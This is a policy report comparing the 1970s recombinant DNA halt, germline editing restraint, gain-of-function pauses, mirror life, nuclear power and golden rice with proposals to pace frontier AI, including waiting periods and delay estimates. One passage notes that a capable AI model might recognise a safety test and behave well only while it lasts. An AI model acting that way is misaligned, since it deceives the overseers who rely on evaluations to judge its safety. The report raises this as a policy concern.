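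*E. coli* lives in human intestines and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists worried that an escaped strain might spread resistance to antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the worry about cancer to 1971, when Paul Berg of Stanford planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. Laboratories were badly prepared for an accident. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and some moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths.

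Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and scientists who reviewed the data at a meeting in January 1973 found no sign that the virus had changed the recipients' cancer rates. At the same meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that those who died might have no connection to the research.

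### Eleven scientists ask for a halt

Boyer described the plasmid results at a conference in June 1973. On the last morning, the scientists still present took about half an hour to decide, by vote, to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned the academy of "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and suggested a study committee. Berg led the committee, which met for one day in April 1974.

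In July 1974 the committee published its letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. For other animal genes the committee asked only for care, so much of the field could continue. It acknowledged that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked for research into the hazards and an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a purpose and a likely end.

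Nobody was legally required to comply. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although the halt covered obvious next steps in their own work. Two decades later, Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists everywhere had observed the halt.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the panel behind the strictest proposal which of its members had handled germs that could cause epidemics. The panelists admitted they had too little experience.

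The most useful idea came from the biologist Sydney Brenner, who promoted the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. If such strains worked, they would do little harm even if filters and airlocks failed to contain them. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation. Fredrickson recalls that this made them more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The next morning all but four or five voted for a provisional statement, though Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen.

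*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of risk with matching precautions. The lowest level required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, and the highest required airlocks and showers. Scientists would still have to defer some experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs. The precautions would start strict and change as researchers learned more. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted the statement as interim rules.

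### Matching the precautions to the experiment

NIH took another sixteen months to write full guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed both a physical and a biological level of containment (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory. The biological levels were EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human gut; EK2, a weakened version in which no more than one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory; and EK3, an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

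The delays in this table are estimates from the dates of the letter, the conference and the guidelines.

| Source of the genes | July 1974 to February 1975 | Rule from June 1976 | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | Mostly allowed | P1 and EK1 | Little or none |
| Mammals other than primates | Allowed with care | P3 and EK2 | Up to two years, until NIH approved weakened bacteria |
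| Humans and other primates | Allowed with care | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 | Up to two years, then possible only in a few P4 laboratories |
| Animal viruses | Halted | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 | Up to two and a half years, then possible only in a few P4 laboratories |
| Potent toxins | Halted | Banned | More than four years |

The seven-month halt was the shortest part of the slowdown. By January 1977 NIH had approved a few EK2 systems, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system. The guidelines also banned the deliberate release of modified organisms.

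NIH enforced the rules mainly through its funding. The rules bound its own laboratories and the researchers it funded, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to their own grants. Companies could choose whether to follow them. Britain wrote similar rules but banned no experiments outright.

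Competition led some researchers to break the rules. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid called pBR322 before NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. A memo in a Bancroft Library oral history shows that NIH certified pBR322 that July, so waiting for certification would have delayed them by a few months.

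### The dispute in Cambridge

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, began hearings on recombinant DNA research on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci and some of the university's scientists objected. In July 1976 the council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city, which it later extended, and appointed a review board of local residents. The board heard months of evidence and decided the research could go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required. The council made these safeguards law in February 1977. They applied to everyone in the city, including companies, which the NIH guidelines did not cover.

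Many scientists had dreaded this kind of local control. But Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Clear rules probably reassured neighbours and investors, although the area's universities would have attracted firms anyway.

### How the evidence loosened the rules

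Infectious disease specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also ran an experiment to test fears about tumour viruses. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not become infected.

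Some of the reassurance came from continuing the research. Biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria generally can't do this, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make them produce a working protein. Berg and Singer add that genes turned out to move between species in nature. A longer halt would have delayed some of these findings.

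NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, eighteen months after the Falmouth meeting. The struggle was tiring, as Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The 1976 guidelines had promised yearly reviews but lacked a clear procedure for making changes. In *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (Yanow, 1979), Singer said the new version included one. Restrictions then fell away quickly in the early 1980s, and high school students now do recombinant DNA experiments.

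### What the delay cost

In 1978 scientists working with the company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria. They built the gene chemically, so they avoided the strictest containment, which applied to DNA from human tissue. American regulators approved the insulin for sale in October 1982, a little over eight years after the July letter. Even if the halt delayed insulin by the full seven months, it accounted for only about 7% of that time. Berg and Singer say that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted because genes were harder to manipulate than expected.

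Patients with diabetes also had an alternative. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), critics pointed out that pig insulin differs from human insulin by a single amino acid and worked for most patients. They wanted better collection of pig pancreases instead of gene splicing. Delaying a medicine is much worse when the disease has no other treatment, as would be the case for many of the cures people hope to get from AI.

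### Were the scientists right?

No one has documented any harm to public health from the technique, and Berg and Singer count millions of experiments without incident. Critics conclude that the scientists frightened the public over nothing. Fredrickson replies that it is unfair to judge the people at Asilomar by what they learned only later. He is right, but they could have made better use of what they did know. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments showing that the laboratory strain rarely passed plasmids on, and one working group had made similar calculations, but the conference moved too fast for participants to take them in. This evidence might have justified looser rules in 1976, but probably not skipping the seven-month halt, since the halt did little harm and few people yet had data.

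The complaint that scientists kept everyone else out is stronger. Berg drew up the invitation list. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. An activist group, Science for the People, sent a letter saying that biologists shouldn't make such decisions without the public, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. The organisers also left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, because time was short and such uses seemed remote. The dispute over heritable gene editing came later. The anniversary essay *Taking responsibility* argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually led to distrust.

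NIH's role was awkward too, because it was regulating research that it also promoted. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against making NIH the regulator.

Few people at Asilomar had much money at stake, and only about five of the listed participants came from company laboratories. But commercial interest was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the halt, and Boyer co-founded Genentech two months before the guidelines came out. A request for restraint in 1980 would have faced much more resistance.

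Soviet scientists also attended, and one told the meeting that scientists could be united even in a politically divided world. At the time, the Soviet government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The halt worked among researchers who published their results, but nobody knows how well it would have restrained governments that hid theirs.

According to the history magazine Distillations, Berg told a television journalist in 1977 that speaking out had been "the right thing to do" in the circumstances, but he was unsure whether he would do it again. By 1995 he and Singer thought that scientists had gained from their caution. But in 2004 Berg wrote that the same approach would not settle disputes such as those over embryonic stem cells, where people disagree about values as well as risks.

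For the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, organisers deliberately invited a wider group. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports more than 300 participants, including regulators, artists and undergraduates. Their discussions led to 27 "entreaties" on the future of biotechnology, which Rice University published as a reference for policymakers. The entreaties are appeals, whereas the smaller 1975 meeting produced working rules within a day of closing. Berg's narrow guest list may have helped him get an agreement in four days, but may also have caused the distrust that followed.

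### The same conditions in AI

Recombinant DNA was a small field in 1974, and the people who signed the letter ran laboratories, so they could stop the work themselves. Even fewer organisations can train frontier AI models, which should make an agreement easier. But most of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter cannot halt their companies' projects, and the executives who can must consider their investors and rivals. AI also moves faster. Biologists took thirteen months from the first warning to the halt. If time horizons double every three and a half months, they grow about thirteenfold in that time.

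AI has no equivalent of NIH. Private investment and sales fund the frontier companies, so no government can stop a project by refusing a grant. Control over advanced chips is the nearest substitute, because developers need chips as much as biologists needed funding. The June 2026 export controls showed that the US government can also force a model off the market, but they did not stop Anthropic from developing the next one. American grants had some influence in Europe, but neither grants nor voluntary rules would give the US government much influence over Chinese developers.

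Researchers in the 1970s could test the dangers of recombinant DNA cheaply and fairly safely. If the polyoma experiment had gone badly, some mice in a sealed building would have fallen ill. The results also stayed valid, because a strain that was harmless in 1977 was still harmless in 1979. But a safety result for one AI model may not hold for its successor, and a capable model might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

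Biological containment was also much more thorough than anything AI developers have. To qualify as EK2, a strain had to have a survival rate outside the laboratory below one in 100 million. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data left the model with most of its hacking skill. Physical containment is weaker for AI too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Governments could copy the graded rules, but they would have trouble assigning the grades. A biologist knew before starting whether the DNA came from a plant or a monkey, and could look up the precautions. AI developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. The DNA rules also became easier to follow after 1976, because the feared organisms turned out to be harmless. AI rules may have to get stricter as models become more capable, while companies have more money at stake in each new model.

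## Comparing germline editing and other slowed technologies

Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, helped write another call for restraint in December 2015, this time on germline editing. Germline editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that a child and its descendants inherit the change. Since then, scientists and governments have tried to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. People have also held back virus research, nuclear power and modified crops, for different reasons and with very different drawbacks.

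### Why a mistake would be hard to undo

Doctors already edit somatic cells, whose DNA patients don't pass on to their children. In 2023 American regulators approved the first treatment made with the editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell repairs the cut, ideally by copying a corrected sequence that scientists supply. Sometimes CRISPR cuts in the wrong place, or the cell repairs the cut badly.

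Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a further problem with editing embryos. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, which may differ from the rest. In an example from Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), an edit meant to prevent liver disease might fail because the unedited cells grew into the liver.

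A failed somatic treatment harms one patient. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), from the organisers of the 2015 summit, warned, however, that germline changes would be difficult to remove from the population and would not stay in one country. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan, argues that new molecular methods of reversing an edit could change this and that they undermine the case for prohibition. But doctors would still have to find an edited person's descendants and get their consent to treatment.

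### From the first summit to the first edited children

In 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in China edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, report that the experiment divided scientists and that some in the West condemned even this laboratory work. Also in 2015, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on germline editing.

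The summit's organisers, who met in Washington that December, instead wanted laboratory research to continue, including on embryos, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. They said it would be "irresponsible" to go further until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. They also wanted scientists and governments to revisit the question regularly.

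In a 2017 report, the US National Academies were more open to eventual use. They thought doctors might one day edit embryos to prevent certain serious diseases, under strict oversight, and they did not ask for a moratorium. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of such documents, relays the German Ethics Council's observation that expert opinion had shifted from ruling out heritable editing while the risks were unknown to allowing it once researchers had measured them accurately. Neither position allowed heritable editing in 2017, but an ambitious scientist could read the second as a list of tasks to complete.

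In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had altered a gene called CCR5, hoping to protect them from HIV, which their father carried. No one has shown that the edit worked, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father's HIV from reaching his children.

Chinese guidelines had prohibited the use of edited embryos for reproduction since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalties. So in December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. Zou and colleagues point out that the ethics committee at his institution had not followed the rules either. In 2020 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal.

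The organisers of the second summit, which opened in Hong Kong just after the news broke, judged the risks too great for clinical trials. In the same statement they wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards such trials.

### Five years, then ten

In March 2019 a group that again included Berg called for firmer limits. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, proposed that countries stop all reproductive use of the technology while they worked out an international framework, but leave laboratory research alone. It suggested that a five-year moratorium "might be appropriate", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019).

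Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* replied that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who worked in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. They are probably right about him, but he needed a clinic, embryologists and willing colleagues, and some of those people might have refused if they had faced prison.

No worldwide moratorium followed, but national rules had much the same effect. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. In the United States, the main barrier is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has added to spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. Patent holders also restrict germline editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses two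 of the newer editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them on the human germline.

The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", according to NPR Illinois (2023). In May 2025 three societies representing gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), and asked journals and funders to deny recognition to anyone who breaks the rules. They want safety data from several generations of monkeys or apes before anyone considers trials in people.

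The change from five years to ten shows how hard it is to choose an end date in advance. A five-year moratorium that began in March 2019 would have ended in 2024, two years before researchers at Columbia University published tests on human embryos in September 2026. They used base editing, a gentler method than CRISPR's original cut, and in some experiments the intended edit reached every cell. But Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes large deletions and other unpredictable changes, and Dieter Egli, who led the work, says nobody can yet use the method safely to have children.

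### Companies enter the field

The three societies were responding partly to new competition. Hardly anyone had tried to turn embryo editing into a business until 2025, when three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, showed an interest. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders quarreled. It had operated for about four months, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Preventive has $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI.

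Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that she wants to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Her company says it will work only in the United States and obey the law there. But Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and Max Berry, co-founder of another company, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with enough money "you could probably get this done" overseas in 12 to 24 months. The gene therapy societies think understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

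In November 2026, no country's law yet explicitly permitted heritable editing. South Africa had come closest. Its health authorities issued guidelines in 2024 that were more encouraging than other countries', but the national research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing in 2025 after objections. Scientists, lawyers and patient advocates met in Pretoria in October 2026 to discuss heritable editing but did not decide whether to allow it.

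### What the restraint achieved

Only He Jiankui is publicly known to have broken the consensus, and three children were born from his experiments, including one in 2019. Laboratory research continued and gave people better reasons for caution. In June 2026, biologists at Cambridge and elsewhere also used base editing to study what the NANOG gene does in early embryos. Restraint that applies only to the dangerous step can therefore last a long time without stopping people from learning.

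Restraint on germline editing has also sacrificed little medical benefit. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only those whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Researchers who examined 19 diseases estimated in 2019 that fewer than a dozen American births a year were to such couples. Even if editing had been safe since 2015, the restraint would have affected fewer than about 130 births in the United States over eleven years. The number could be larger in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease may put thousands of couples in this position.

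The weakest part of the 2015 agreement is its demand for "broad societal consensus", because nobody said how to measure one. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, a majority in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. In 16 of them, a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A company and its opponents could therefore both cite the survey. The 2025 statement against superintelligence has the same problem, because it would end the prohibition once there was strong public support.

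Restraint on embryo editing may also face harder tests than it has so far. He Jiankui has served his sentence and is vowing to resume work on edited babies, Stein (2025) reports. Berry thinks there is almost no market for preventing disease and that customers will want taller or cleverer children. Scientists doubt that anyone knows how to produce them, because so many genes and so much of a child's environment affect these traits. If someone learned how, governments would be much more tempted to abandon restraint than they have been so far.

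### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed kind makes dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn which natural strains are dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

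The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them. Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 they ruled that some experiments with bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, funded by an American grant, fell outside the pause unless the new viruses grew much better than the originals. The NIH later said that the viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. Critics still thought officials had drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

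The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal. By then its advisers had a long assessment of the risks and benefits, but scientists still disagreed about whether the knowledge was worth the danger. President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding in May 2025. A pause can give officials time to write a procedure without settling the argument that led to the pause. The first pause also did not restrain laboratories funded by foreign governments.

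### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it. If one escaped and found enough food, it could infect people, animals and crops in many countries.

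In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in the journal *Science* that nobody create a mirror organism, one built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They thought creating one was at least ten years away. Some had been working towards it themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who changed course after studying the dangers. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

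Restraint on mirror bacteria was about the easiest kind to agree on, because nobody had one to sell, few laboratories had the skills to make one, and chemists could get most of the expected medical benefits another way. Nobody knows whether the agreement will last when the work becomes easier. This is also the only case here in which scientists asked for a halt so long before anyone could take the dangerous step. AI companies can't stop that early, because the models they sell today are already steps towards the ones people fear.

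### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had much greater economic value than germline editing, and nobody agreed to slow it. From the late 1960s, reactors became more expensive and took longer to build, partly because of stricter regulation. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 increased public opposition. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged construction. Nuclear plants supplied over 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and now supply about 9%.

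In 2017 the researcher Peter Lang estimated that, without the slowdown, nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015, mostly from air pollution. He assumed that costs would have kept falling and construction would have kept growing as they had before, and that the extra reactors would have replaced coal and gas. Few industries keep up their early growth for forty years, so the true number may be far lower. Lang's own lower estimate for the extra electricity is little more than a third of his higher one.

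Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident gives firmer evidence, because economists could see which power plants replaced them. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants mainly replaced the reactors, and estimated that the added pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued the total harm at around $12 billion a year, far more than the likely cost of the accidents and waste that Germany avoided.

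Slowing a technology therefore does the most harm when people use something more dangerous in its place. Without better AI, doctors and engineers would mostly keep using the models they already have. The delay would still lead to deaths if better models could have produced new cures, but it would not add a new source of deaths the way the German coal plants did.

### Golden rice

Genetically modified crops were slowed in only part of the world. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, while farmers in the United States and Argentina planted them on a large scale. The most disputed delay concerns golden rice, which scientists announced in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries.

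In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because Golden Rice was delayed. Using a model of option value, they found that the delay was justified only if the government believed approval carried risks or other costs worth at least $199 million a year.

Their estimate rests on the doubtful assumption that golden rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a version with much more followed only in 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists were not the main cause of the delay, because the rice had still not yielded well enough in field trials. But opposition has also mattered. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permission in April 2024 because it was not satisfied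 that the rice was safe.

### The cases side by side

The table adds the halt on recombinant DNA for comparison. In several of these cases nobody had promised to stop, so "who went ahead" includes people who broke no agreement.

| What people slowed | Who slowed it | How long | Who went ahead | What they learned | What it cost | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then funders | Seven months, then years of strict rules | A few researchers who broke the later rules | The feared organisms were harmless | Months to a few years of research | Yes |
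| Births from edited embryos | Scientists and governments | Since 2015 | He Jiankui | Newer editing tools still damage embryos | Fewer than a dozen US births a year | No |
| Gain-of-function research | US government | Three years | Exempted projects and foreign laboratories | Dangerous work is hard to define | Up to three years' delay for 11 projects | Yes, but a new halt began in 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists | Since 2024 | Nobody known | Too early to tell | Very little so far | No |
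| Nuclear power | Regulators, voters and investors | Since the 1970s | France for decades, later China | Coal kills far more people | Up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 | In some countries |
| Golden rice | Regulators, courts and breeding problems | Since the early 2000s | The Philippines, 2021 to 2024 | Early versions were not ready | 1.4 million life years in India in a decade | No |

Slowdowns that do little harm tend to come from scientists who forbid one narrow step and keep studying everything around it. The two most harmful slowdowns had no agreed goal, so no particular finding could end them. They also held back finished or nearly finished products that would have benefited millions of people.

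### Do societies often give up valuable technologies?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people do not inevitably build a technology just because it is profitable. She lists technologies that she thinks people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, modified foods, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, she says that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that economic forces are weaker than many assume.

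Grace also questions whether dangerous AI is valuable. If a machine would probably kill whoever switched it on, its makers have no more reason to build it than to build something useless. They might still build it by mistake, or because they overestimated their odds. A company head who sees a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of enormous wealth has more reason to build it than one who expects to die, and much of the argument about AI is over which of them is right.

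Her list shows that restraint is possible but not how often it works, because she chose cases in which a technology had been slowed. If she found ten, the success rate would be 25% if people had considered restraining 40 tempting technologies, but only 2.5% if they had considered 400. The table above has the same limitation. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, the research group Grace helped to found, has it too, since its researchers look specifically for cases in which people resisted. A fairer test would start from every serious call for restraint in, say, the 1970s and follow what happened to each technology. The bias could also work the other way, because people may have abandoned some dangerous ideas so early that nobody remembers them.

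Restraint that has worked so far may not last. If there were a 10% chance each year that somebody would break the consensus against editing babies, there would be a 48% chance of no breach in seven years. The lack of breaches since 2019 is therefore weak evidence about the next decade.

Some of these technologies were also less tempting than they seem. Grace notes that countries barely pursue human gene editing even though it might make them more competitive, but nobody knows how to edit embryos for intelligence, so a government that bans embryo editing gives up little today. Golden rice and nuclear power had technical or financial problems as well as opponents, so caution was not the only thing that held them back.

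Frontier AI offers far more money than germline editing. Preventive's $30 million is tiny beside an industry on which much of the American stock market now depends. Users also see the benefits of a new model within days, while an edited child would take years to grow up. AI has military value that golden rice and edited babies lack, so governments would have more reason to cheat on an agreement to slow it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Grace's list of slowed technologies does include nuclear and biological weapons, but she adds that these may not have been very useful.

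Nuclear power is her best answer to the argument from profit. Electricity is very valuable, yet many rich countries chose to build fewer reactors than they could have. But they could do this without losing ground to other countries, because a French reactor did not threaten Germany's security or make German power stations obsolete. A country that kept improving AI while others slowed down might gain an advantage over them in trade and war.

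Restraint is easier for AI in one respect, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and a large staff. An embryo editor could work in an ordinary fertility clinic, and one founder of Preventive has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. A lone scientist like He Jiankui is therefore less likely to break an agreement on frontier AI than a large company or a government.

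## Turning a chosen pace into a rule

A company can't follow an instruction to go at "half speed" until somebody says what its staff must do differently. They might have to use fewer chips for research, wait before using a new model in the laboratory, or pass a test before going further. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts such rules into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into improving AI, safety gates require companies to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits cap progress over a given time. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence.

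Input limits are currently popular, partly because people who dislike safety regulation can support them. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, and David Sacks, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, has taken a similar position. Leicht argues that even enthusiasts for fast AI have a reason to accept pacing, because a government frightened by sudden progress might otherwise take control of the industry. He expects politicians to act soon, whether or not anyone has prepared a good rule. Without one, he thinks, they might close a laboratory or two, or forbid new models. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June suggests his fear is reasonable.

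### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a US law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth element would regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

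Amodei's proposed speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days after training it. An agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version before any law requires it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

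A 60-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous one. In an illustration made for this report, each new model lets a company do research *s* times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of *w* days, the staff get through only *w*/*s* days' worth of work, so the next model arrives

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days late, provided that it takes longer to build than the wait lasts.

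| Waiting period | Delay per model if each speeds up research by 30% | Delay per model if each doubles research speed | Most links possible in a year's chain of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 14 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 21 days | 45 days | 4 |

A waiting period therefore has little effect when models improve gradually and a larger effect when they improve in leaps. The last column shows how well it would protect against an explosion. In the extreme forecast, a major leap would happen every day and each model would help build the next, forming a chain of 365 links a year. With a 60-day wait, companies could still train a model every day, but only with help from models at least 60 days old.

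The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays with a much more detailed model of how AI speeds up research. The first two columns of figures come from Lifland, and the last from Gould and Bostock, who used the group's model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
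| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay is longer for later milestones, probably because companies go through more generations of models before reaching them. Lifland's figures for the legal version assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He calls the second assumption generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps its wait in place throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, although so far it has promised only an experiment.

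Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining gains only two to three days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the run has moved from November to January, and when it starts it can use whatever the researchers have discovered by then.

### Six generations at 14 days each

Häggström finds Anthropic's offer absurdly small. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its models, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. Under these assumptions, both of which he considers optimistic, the rule would delay progress by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months.

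The second one certainly is. If each model speeds up research by 30%, a 14-day wait in the illustration above would gain a total of about 19 days over six generations. A 60-day wait would gain 83 days, about what Häggström claims for the 14-day wait. By his method, 60 days would gain almost a year and 90 days about 18 months, which may be why he is so annoyed that Amodei recommends those waits for everyone but won't adopt them alone.

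Lifland sees the trial as useful practice. Anthropic could find out whether staff can tell capabilities research from other work, how often they ask for exceptions, and whether outside evaluators would notice a breach. A commenter on *Doing something once is in general extremely helpful for doing it later* doubts that trial runs teach much, because pandemic measures involve so many things nobody can control. That objection is weaker here, since Anthropic controls its own staff and computers. The trial would be more useful if Anthropic published what went wrong.

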